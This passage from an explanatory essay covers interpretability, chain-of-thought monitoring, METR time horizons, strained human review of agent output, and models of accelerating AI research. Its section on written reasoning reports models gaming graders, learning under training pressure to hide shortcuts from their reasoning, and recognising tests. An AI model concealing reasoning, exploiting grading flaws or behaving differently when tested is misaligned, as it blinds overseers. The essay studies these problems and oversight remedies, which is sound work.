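A newer method describes a model's activations in plain English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe a set of activations and another to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Both copies received a higher reward when the reconstruction was more accurate. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model treated a situation as a test but did not write that it was one. However, the training rewards descriptions only for helping with the reconstruction, so a fluent description could be false, and the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods.

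Researchers use other tools to look for the intermediate steps of a calculation. The October 2026 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* presents a new version of the *Jacobian lens*, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its layers. The new version was better at revealing the intermediate ideas a model used to reach its answer.

### How much of a model researchers can explain

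Researchers have no agreed measure of how much of a model's behaviour they can explain. One approach is to replace a model's activations with a reconstruction made from known features and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He also warned that the usual way of reporting such results made them look better than they were, because pretraining loss gets harder to reduce as it falls. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 therefore undoes far more training than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0.

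*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from Goodfire, a company that specializes in studying the inside of networks. Its researchers removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The model's performance therefore seems to depend mostly on a small share of the activations. But this doesn't mean that anyone understands the remaining 8%, which would still be 32 million out of 400 million activations. Bushnaq's warning about small changes in loss applies here too. It is also unclear how well the result carries over to the leading companies' models, whose designs are secret.

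Researchers can therefore explain some behaviours almost completely, as with the 129 questions, but are a long way from explaining a whole model. Two leading teams no longer make that their main aim. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving specific safety problems. Anthropic's team made a similar announcement on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to concentrate on fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts, but now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes detecting bad behaviour that a model's written reasoning does not reveal, and finding the causes of incidents such as attacks on real computer systems. These changes fit the weak reading but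 do not prove it. Lindsey mostly cites the growing urgency of safety work, and does not claim that full understanding is impossible.

### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Written reasoning is *readable* if people can understand it, and *faithful* if it reflects what actually led to the answer. A student who copies a friend's answer and then invents the working has written something readable but unfaithful.

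A model's written reasoning is more likely to be faithful when a task is hard. Most people can work out 7 × 8 in their heads, but they need paper for 4,729 × 8,316, and their answer depends on what they write down. The same seems to be true of language models. METR (2025) describes a Google DeepMind paper which found, contrary to earlier results, that written reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. In one experiment, models had to solve a difficult problem in one science while making their reasoning appear to be about another. A second model judged whether the text contained hidden reasoning. The models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had trouble hiding their reasoning from it.

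Written reasoning can also help a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* describes an experiment in which GPT-4o read the reasoning of a more capable model, o3-mini, as it worked on programming tasks. GPT-4o could detect when o3-mini was cheating, for example by exploiting a flaw in how its work was graded. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than looking only at o3-mini's actions and output.

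Developers can penalize a model whenever its reasoning reveals an intention to cheat. In OpenAI's experiments, a little of this training made agents more capable and better behaved, but under stronger pressure the models learned to hide their intentions. The essay *The Most Forbidden Technique* concludes that developers should never train a model against the evidence they use to catch it misbehaving, because they will lose that evidence when they most need it.

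Google later ran into this problem by accident, as Dragan and Popa (2026) reported in October in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one small training run of a model that Google did not release, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related words appeared, fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty was probably responsible.

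Anyone who counted only suspicious words would have thought the model was improving. If it took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and the total rose by 26%, as the signs in its solutions did, the number it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459. The written reasoning still revealed most of the shortcuts, but it had become a much worse measure of how many there were.

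Written reasoning may also become less informative without any such mistake. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This follows from the earlier point about difficulty, because as models improve, fewer tasks require them to write out their reasoning.

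Some models can also control what they write while they reason. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, but nobody knew at its release because the relevant test did not yet exist. The ability is harmless in itself, but it would help a model keep incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning. OpenAI has described a related trend in which models increasingly reason about how people might be grading or supervising them. It warns that models may stop writing such thoughts in a form people can read.

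### Foreign, too large or legible

The evidence so far best supports a qualified version of the weak reading. Machine reasoning is too large for anyone to grasp as a whole, but people can understand many parts of it. They can trace some errors to a single feature and learn new chess ideas from a machine's solutions. However, researchers can explain only fragments of a large model's activity, and the reasoning a model writes out can omit what matters most, so it would be too optimistic to call machine reasoning mostly understandable.

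There is little evidence that any of this reasoning differs in kind from human reasoning. The researchers' successes can't rule out the ideas McGinn described as closed to human minds, but supporters of the strong reading have not yet identified one in a machine.

A better version of the AlphaZero experiment could look for a concept that machines can use but people cannot learn. Researchers would keep the concepts that people failed to learn, provided that other machines learned them easily and played better as a result. Experts would get months of lessons on these concepts instead of a few puzzles, while a comparison group studied ordinary positions for the same length of time. If some concepts helped every machine but no expert could learn them by any teaching method, that would be the first direct evidence for the strong reading. Researchers should also try this in mathematics, where a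 proof checker could confirm that the machine's idea worked.

Researchers could measure how legible a model is by testing how long an explanation has to be before it is useful. They might collect 1,000 of a model's decisions and write explanations of one page, ten pages and a hundred pages. People would read the explanations and predict how each decision would change if one fact were different, and the researchers would run the model to check the predictions. If people could predict 95% of the changes from one page, including those in unusual and dangerous cases, the model would be mostly legible. If accuracy kept rising with length well past what anyone has time to read, Yampolskiy would be right that people have to choose between an accurate explanation and one they can understand.

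## Whether tests and human review keep up with systems that work on their own

Explanations and checks help only if somebody has time to use them. A person reviewing a single answer can ask questions and look things up, but an agent that works for days may take thousands of actions and write more than its supervisor could read in a month. Developers therefore test agents before relying on them and afterwards review part of their work. Both methods take skilled people's time, and the amount available grows far more slowly than the agents' output.

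### What "without human intervention" covers

Writers who describe AI as acting without human intervention may mean any of four things: no person sets the goal, no person carries out the steps, no person approves the result, or no person can stop the work. A washing machine carries out every step by itself, but its owner chooses the programme, inspects the clothes and can switch it off. An AI agent asked to make a website faster has more freedom, because it also chooses the smaller goals along the way.

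Present systems have taken over the steps of a task much more than they have taken over choosing the goals. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

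*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines figures that Anthropic has published on the same question. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, and AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of it. When Claude leads, it completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the output.

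Machines are also starting to set some of the smaller goals. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, has described the steps by which companies adopt AI. He placed Anthropic on the third, where automatic reviews check most of the agents' work and people deal with the exceptions. The company was pushing towards the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents itself and hundreds or thousands of them run at once. People would still choose the overall aim but not most of the individual tasks.

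Approval is harder to assess, because people can approve work they have not examined. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic's definition of leading doesn't require the supervisor to understand the output. A manager could approve 200 changes in a morning without reading any of them, and each approval would still count as an intervention. In 2024 a group of scientists, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, called for a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Such a rule achieves little if people give approval without checking what they are approving.

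The power to stop an agent also depends on somebody noticing a reason to use it. Wiener's factory owner could have switched off his bottle machine at any time in those six months. Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a customer's records, can't be undone however quickly someone reacts. So "without human intervention" describes fairly well how agents carry out steps, but it is wrong about who chooses the main goals and who can stop the work. Whether the work is also approved without human intervention depends on how closely people check it, and therefore on the quality of their tests and reviews.

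### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known test of how much an agent can do by itself is METR's *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal, and a program can score the result.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.
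3. The agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which gives the agent's estimated chance of success on tasks of each length.
5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve has roughly the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that an agent has a horizon of two hours and *b* is 1. Its chance of success is 80% on half-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. It reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person about 73 seconds. An agent can therefore have an impressive horizon and still be too unreliable to leave alone with anything important. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately.

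An agent with a 50% chance of success can also be much more reliable at some tasks than at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A supervisor who knew which tasks were in each group could decide which ones to give GPT-5, but the horizon alone doesn't identify them.

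The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and an agent can run all night without achieving anything. A thousand one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them separately. METR has in mind work such as repairing a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem. The people it times are new to the task, so a two-hour task is one that a new contractor could do in two hours. An employee who already knew the project might need much less time.

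### Where the tests run out

METR's tasks became too easy in 2026. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. In March, METR (2026) noted that none of the tasks was longer than 30 hours.

The estimates for the best models then became very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She did not take the exact figure literally. In May, the estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

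A calculation shows why this happens. Suppose two agents have horizons of 100 and 200 hours, and all 31 of the long tasks take a person 20 hours. With *b* equal to 1, the first agent should succeed at about 26 of them and the second at about 28. The second agent's horizon is twice as long, but the tasks are so easy for both agents that their scores differ by only about two tasks. Luck, or a mistake in one task's instructions, could easily hide that difference.

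The choice of curve also affects the estimated horizons. METR fits one curve to easy and hard tasks together, so a few failures on very easy tasks flatten it, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. For recent models, METR found that other reasonable curves reduced the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI system rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs to do it. He found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

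The human times are uncertain as well. METR leaves out people's failed attempts, so it may record a fairly short time for a task that most people failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, recalculated the horizons in several ways. Taking account of failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the ordinary differences between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon might really be 5 hours or 28. But every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change the trend. The trend is therefore much better established than any one model's horizon, which is little help to someone deciding whether a particular agent is safe to use.

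METR responded with longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives the new results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. But most of the figures for how long the new tasks take people are estimates.

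METR will find it hard to replace those estimates with measurements. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about tenfold in a year. Suppose METR wanted 30 tasks at the horizon and three people to attempt each one. This would take 3,600 hours of skilled work with a horizon of 40 hours, and 36,000 hours a year later. Even if 90 people worked at once, they would need ten weeks, and by then the horizon would have grown by more than 50%. To keep up, evaluators therefore have to rely increasingly on guesses about how long people would take.

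Other tests have the same problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* describes an attempt to measure how well GPT-6 Astra works when it cannot write out its reasoning. The model nearly exhausted the tasks, so the researchers could only place its time horizon between eight minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. They had predicted that such horizons might exceed seven minutes by 2028.

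METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, partly because several people examine any run that looks like cheating. It has either not evaluated some notable models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, or not yet published their time horizons. Models can sometimes recognize a test, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they behave at other times. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that tests of one agent may not predict what many will do together, since a group can have dangerous abilities that none of its members has.

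### Ordinary work and judgement

Agents do worse when no program can score the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks of this kind from METR's November tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar" for designing evaluations, while the best models a year earlier were clearly below it.

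AI's failure to design useful evaluations matters because people still have to write the tests for systems that complete a week's work in much less than a week. If AI could write good tests of AI, testing might speed up along with everything else.

Companies' own records also show agents doing less well at everyday work than on METR's original tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often agents finish a research task without human help:

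| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI concluded people are still central to AI development.

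Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such records to argue that METR's chart gives a misleading picture of real work. At an 80% success rate, he put the horizon for everyday research at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times longer. The gap is probably real, since METR itself found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. But its size is doubtful, because Naam compared the companies' figures with horizons he had extrapolated from other benchmarks rather than measured. Companies may also count a task as a failure if an employee stepped in to save time, even though the agent would have finished it eventually.

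A smaller study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids some of these difficulties. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and judged them by the standard Epoch expects of an employee. All six fell short, including the two that scored highest on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. One organization's tasks can't represent all work, but the result is a reason not to treat a top score as proof of competence.

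These weaknesses benefit supervisors, who see more of an agent's work when they have to keep helping it. A researcher who steps in every 20 minutes reads at least part of what the agent has done since the last time. This incidental review disappears as agents need less help. Judging by OpenAI's figures, it had already disappeared from nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks by October, and in those tasks the researcher might see nothing until the agent had finished.

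### More work than people can read

Bodkin and colleagues tried to measure what happens to human review as machines write more code. They studied the public records of open-source projects from 224 organizations. Programmers propose each change to these projects in a *pull request*, which other people can review before it is added to the shared code. The study compared early 2024, before programming agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026.

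The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the spring of 2026 than in early 2024, and the increase was 202% for contributors who showed signs of using AI. The share of changes that another person formally reviewed fell much less than the amount of code grew. It stayed at about 80% for changes without signs of AI use. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes made with AI, but this gap vanished when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight.

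However, reviewers seem to have looked less closely. By June 2026, they were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Contributors who used AI were submitting 3.02 times as much code, so reviewers were probably writing about as many comments in total as before (3.02 × 0.36 ≈ 1.09). This estimate is rough because the figures for code volume and comment rate come from somewhat different groups of changes, but it is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention.

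Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. A careful reviewer may read 500 lines and find nothing to comment on, and some of the extra code may be simple and repetitive. People can also hide their use of AI, and the researchers could trace it in only 17% of changes by the end of the study. The lowest review rates, sometimes below 30%, were for 42 accounts that each submitted at least 300 changes in one quarter. The researchers identified these accounts by their volume, not by whether they used AI, and even in early 2024 other people reviewed only about half of such accounts' changes.

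Nobody outside the leading AI companies has comparable data about them, and the available testimony gives reason to doubt that human review is keeping up. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, described having to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first had written. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on programming agents, which buys far more text than anyone could read in a day.

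As with a machine's reasoning, people may fail to follow its work because there is too much of it or because its ideas are unfamiliar. A reviewer with one free afternoon cannot read 50,000 lines of ordinary code, though she would understand any page of it. She can read a two-page proof in that time, but she won't be able to follow it if it depends on ideas she has never learned. A company can deal with too much work to review by hiring reviewers, giving them more time, examining a sample or running fewer agents. These measures won't help if nobody available understands the ideas. People then need better explanations, new concepts, or a way to check the result without understanding it.

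Bodkin and colleagues expect AI to produce more work than people can review long before it produces work that experts cannot understand. They are probably right about software, since most of the complaints there are about having too much to read. Mathematics is a partial exception, because more reviewers would not necessarily have made the machine-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture easier to understand.

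Over time, people who have too much machine work to review can also become less able to understand it. In an experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite, Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who used AI while learning a new code library became worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding faults. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a similar danger for whole professions. Experts learn to judge work partly by doing routine tasks when they are young. If companies automate those tasks, fewer people will later be able to review what the machines do.

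Catalini and colleagues compare the cost of having a machine do a task with the cost of verifying the result. The first falls as computing gets cheaper, while the second depends on human time and falls much more slowly. More and more tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Companies still have a reason to automate them, because they keep the profits while other people bear much of the risk. Using AI to check AI may only create false confidence if both systems have the same blind spots.

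This is an economic model, not a measurement, and it probably overestimates how much human time checking must take. Buzzard needed to read very little of Claude's proof of Fermat's last theorem, and the same may be true in any field where people can state exactly what they want. The model is more convincing about work such as choosing a research direction or advising on a pension law, where an expert has to spend time on the result to tell whether it is any good.

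### Testing the people who approve the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose examining the supervisors instead of reading everything the machines produce. In a *comprehension audit*, independent auditors choose an important piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it in detail. At short notice, they then question the people responsible for perhaps 90 minutes about how it works, why they built it that way and how it can fail. These people may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer the questions. At least one of them must show adequate understanding of each important aspect. If they fail, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work until they have fixed the problem.

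Auditors can sample projects at random to check whether people still understand them. If people fail to understand 25% of their projects, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand 5%, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. Audits are therefore practical for detecting a general decline in understanding, but much less useful for finding a rare fault. If an agent has sabotaged one project out of 10,000, 90 random audits have less than a 1% chance of including it.

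One advantage of the proposal is that employees are more likely to read a project if they may soon have to explain it. Experiments from the 1990s found that people check automated advice more carefully when they feel accountable for the decision. The audits would also give companies a definite point at which to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research is automated, but neither has named a level at which it would stop.

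The audits have several weaknesses, many of which Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge. No company has tried them, and the standards for grading are untested. Employees might cram before the meeting. Few outside organizations have the necessary expertise, and most depend on AI companies for access, which gives them a reason not to be too critical. Companies can also limit what outsiders publish, as Anthropic did with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A company that fears losing its lead will be tempted to weaken the audits, unless its rivals have to accept them too.

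The audits also leave out the hardest part, which is explaining why the resulting model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can fully do that. Employees only have to explain the code, the data and the experiments. A team could pass with full marks and still release a model whose goals it had misjudged. The audits would show whether people understand how they are building a model, which is a lower standard than understanding the model itself. That standard is still worth meeting, because people who don't know how they trained a model are unlikely to find out why it went wrong.

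### Separating volume from difficulty

An experiment could test whether reviewers miss faults in agents' work because there is too much to check or because they don't understand it. Researchers would plant serious faults in the work and independently vary its length, how unfamiliar its ideas are, and how much time reviewers get. If reviewers missed faults in long, ordinary programs but found them when given another week, the problem would be volume, whereas faults that experts missed in short but unfamiliar work, even with unlimited time, would indicate a lack of understanding. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether this second problem was growing.

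Companies could run a version of this on their real work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a proposal by Chan and colleagues to direct an AI system to sabotage research and see whether the usual safeguards detect it. To measure how well people are keeping up, the company would have to record what its employees noticed separately from what its automatic monitors did. It could also count the serious faults that were found only after release, and how long each had gone undiscovered. If people continued to find the same share of faults before release while the agents' output grew tenfold, human review would be keeping up. If the share fell, the company would have to slow its agents down, find a more efficient way to check their work, or acknowledge that it was approving work it no longer understood.

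## When self-improvement speeds itself up

A company can more easily slow its agents down if the next generation of models is a year away than if it is a week away. How much time people will have depends partly on how advances in AI affect the pace of further AI research. AI systems already help to build their successors, and better systems help more. But research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, as Thorstad and Naam argue. Economists have built models to work out which effect is stronger.

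In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because writers mean such different things by it. They ask whether AI could reach *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if companies hire no more people and buy no more chips. Staff numbers at the leading companies have been doubling or tripling every year, and the computing power used to train models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Progress that speeds up now might slow down if that growth stopped.

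### Two feedback loops

*Algorithmic efficiency*, or A, measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. If a new training method reaches that level with half the computing power, A doubles. By 2026, the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, had fallen by a factor of 700. *Capability*, or C, is how well a model performs, which depends on A and on how much computing power goes into training.

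An *elasticity* is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. Suppose doubling the cooks in a kitchen produces 41% more meals. The elasticity of meals with respect to cooks is then 0.5, because 2^0.5 is about 1.41.

In this model, the output that matters is the rate at which researchers improve A, written dA/dt. A affects this rate through two loops:

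- **Directly.** Earlier discoveries may provide tools for new ones, or they may leave only the difficult ones. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found that the elasticity of this loop is well below 1.
- **Through capability.** A higher A produces more capable models, which help to find further improvements.

The strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links, and the total elasticity is the sum of the strengths of the loops. Suppose that a 1% rise in A raises C by 2%, and that each 1% rise in C raises dA/dt by 0.2%. The capability loop has a strength of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the direct loop has a strength of 0.3, the total elasticity is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. If models became twice as useful for research, so that each 1% rise in C raised dA/dt by 0.4%, the total would be 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1.

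Acceleration sustains itself only if this total is greater than 1. Suppose A is 100 and rises by 10 a year, which is 10% growth. When A reaches 200, it has to rise by 20 a year to keep growing at 10%. Steady growth therefore requires the yearly gain to double whenever A doubles, which is an elasticity of 1. With a higher elasticity, the gain more than doubles and the growth rate rises.

### Three kinds of growth

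If the total elasticity is a constant, E, the model becomes dA/dt = A^E. The table shows what happens if A starts at 1. The unit of time could be a month or a decade.

| Total elasticity | Formula | A at t = 1 | A at t = 1.5 | A at t = 1.9 | A at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E = 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.25 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4 |
| E = 1 | e^t | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| E = 1.5 | (1 − t/2)⁻² | 4 | 16 | 400 | infinite |

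With E = 0.5, A grows forever, but each doubling takes 41% longer than the one before. The first takes 0.83 units of time and the tenth takes nearly 19. With E = 1, every doubling takes 0.69 units. With E = 1.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time, as they did into Yudkowsky's four years.

Machines keep designing better machines in all three cases, but only the third leads to an explosion. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but his argument shows only that A keeps rising. An explosion also requires the total elasticity to be above 1.

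Even with E = 1.5, nobody should expect A to become infinite in practice. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that this result comes from treating improvement as continuous. In reality, each successor takes time to design, train and test before it can contribute to the next one, an interval he calls the *generation time*. If the generation time is always one unit and each generation adds A^1.5 to A, the sequence begins 1, 2, 4.8, 15, 76, 740. Growth still accelerates, but A is only 4.8 at t = 2.

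Ord proves that A can become infinite in finite time only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite. Generation times that halve at each step, as in Yudkowsky's example, shrink fast enough, but times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He finds it more plausible that growth would speed up as machines replaced human researchers, settle at a much faster but steady rate, and eventually level off.

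A minimum generation time would also give people at least that long to examine each model. This might not help much, because each model could differ from its predecessor more than the last one did.

### Why automating all research may not be enough

If AI did all the research, the number of researchers would no longer depend on hiring. More efficient software would let the same chips run more automated researchers, who would make the software more efficient still. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper whose authors include Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, model this situation in four steps:

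1. The rate of improvement is proportional to (number of researchers)^λ × A^(1 − β). Here λ measures how much extra researchers add, allowing for duplicated work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.
2. Under full automation, the number of researchers is proportional to A.
3. The rate of improvement is therefore proportional to A^(1 + λ − β).
4. This exponent is greater than 1 only if λ is greater than β.

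If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, the exponent would be 0.2 with a fixed human workforce. Full automation would raise it to 0.7, but because that is still below 1, each doubling would take about 23% longer than the last.

Progress could still jump when research is automated. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run between 2 million and 200 million expert-level AI researchers, if each needs no more than a present model does. A thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress about 32 times faster when λ is 0.5. This would overwhelm most human review even if progress slowed down afterwards, so diminishing returns don't guarantee a gradual transition.

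Full automation isn't necessary either. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) added feedback from the wider economy, where better AI raises output and the extra output funds more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. They found that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances quickly enough. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a lower threshold, with explosive growth once AI performs 13% of tasks, but this figure depends on the doubtful assumption that the tasks only people can do never hold up the rest. Much of the dispute is about such bottlenecks.

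### Where the loop can get stuck

The elasticity was constant in the three cases, but in practice it can fall as one ingredient of research becomes scarce. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each of which uses 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving that process's use of computing power reduces the total from 100 to 75, and halving it again reduces the total to 62.5. No further progress on that process can bring the total below 50. The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the improving process starts at ½ and falls to ⅓ and then ⅕. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which can look like the start of an explosion while it lasts.

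**Human labour** becomes a bottleneck if AI can do only some kinds of research. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick every apple up to a certain height, leaving people to pick the rest. Adding robots of the same height helps only until the low branches are bare. Taller robots would help, but in AI research the high branches include deciding which problems are worth working on, and models have improved more slowly at that.

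**Computing power for experiments** may be harder to replace. Researchers have to test their ideas, and in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and only about 10% for final training runs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four leading companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether extra research labour could make up for a shortage of computing power. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software doesn't solve this problem, because it increases what a given amount of computing power can do by the same factor for experiments and for training. But researchers can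 already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and they may get better at it. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle the question.

**Training compute**, the computing power used for the training runs themselves, may also limit algorithmic progress. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the algorithmic efficiency of pretraining improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. The transformer design, for example, saves much more computing power in large runs than in small ones. Some apparent software progress may therefore have depended on bigger computers, and might slow without them.

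Data is the remaining bottleneck. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Models can instead learn from their own attempts in mathematics and programming, but in biology they may have to wait for experiments.

Money can ease some of these bottlenecks. A company whose models earn more can buy more chips and data, which creates further loops. These loops run more slowly than the software loop because chip factories and power stations take years to build. Local opposition can also stop construction, and it led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

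### Narrow and broad capability

The capability loop requires AI to get better only at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish *narrow* capability, which helps make algorithms more efficient, from *broad* capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capability could accelerate on its own. For example, each model might find more efficient ways to train the next but give no better medical advice, because better advice would require patient data that nobody has collected.

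Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably extend to mathematics, games and software in general, where people can also check AI's answers most easily. But narrow progress could spread. A system optimizing only for a benchmark score might discover how to learn from very few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere.

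The distinction also matters for claims about infinite capability. Ord gives the example of a system that researchers rate by how long it works, on average, before making a mistake. If its error rate falls to zero, this number becomes infinite, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at certain tasks and may still be unable to do many others.

### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

To compare their condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrote it as a product of three numbers, which has to be greater than 1:

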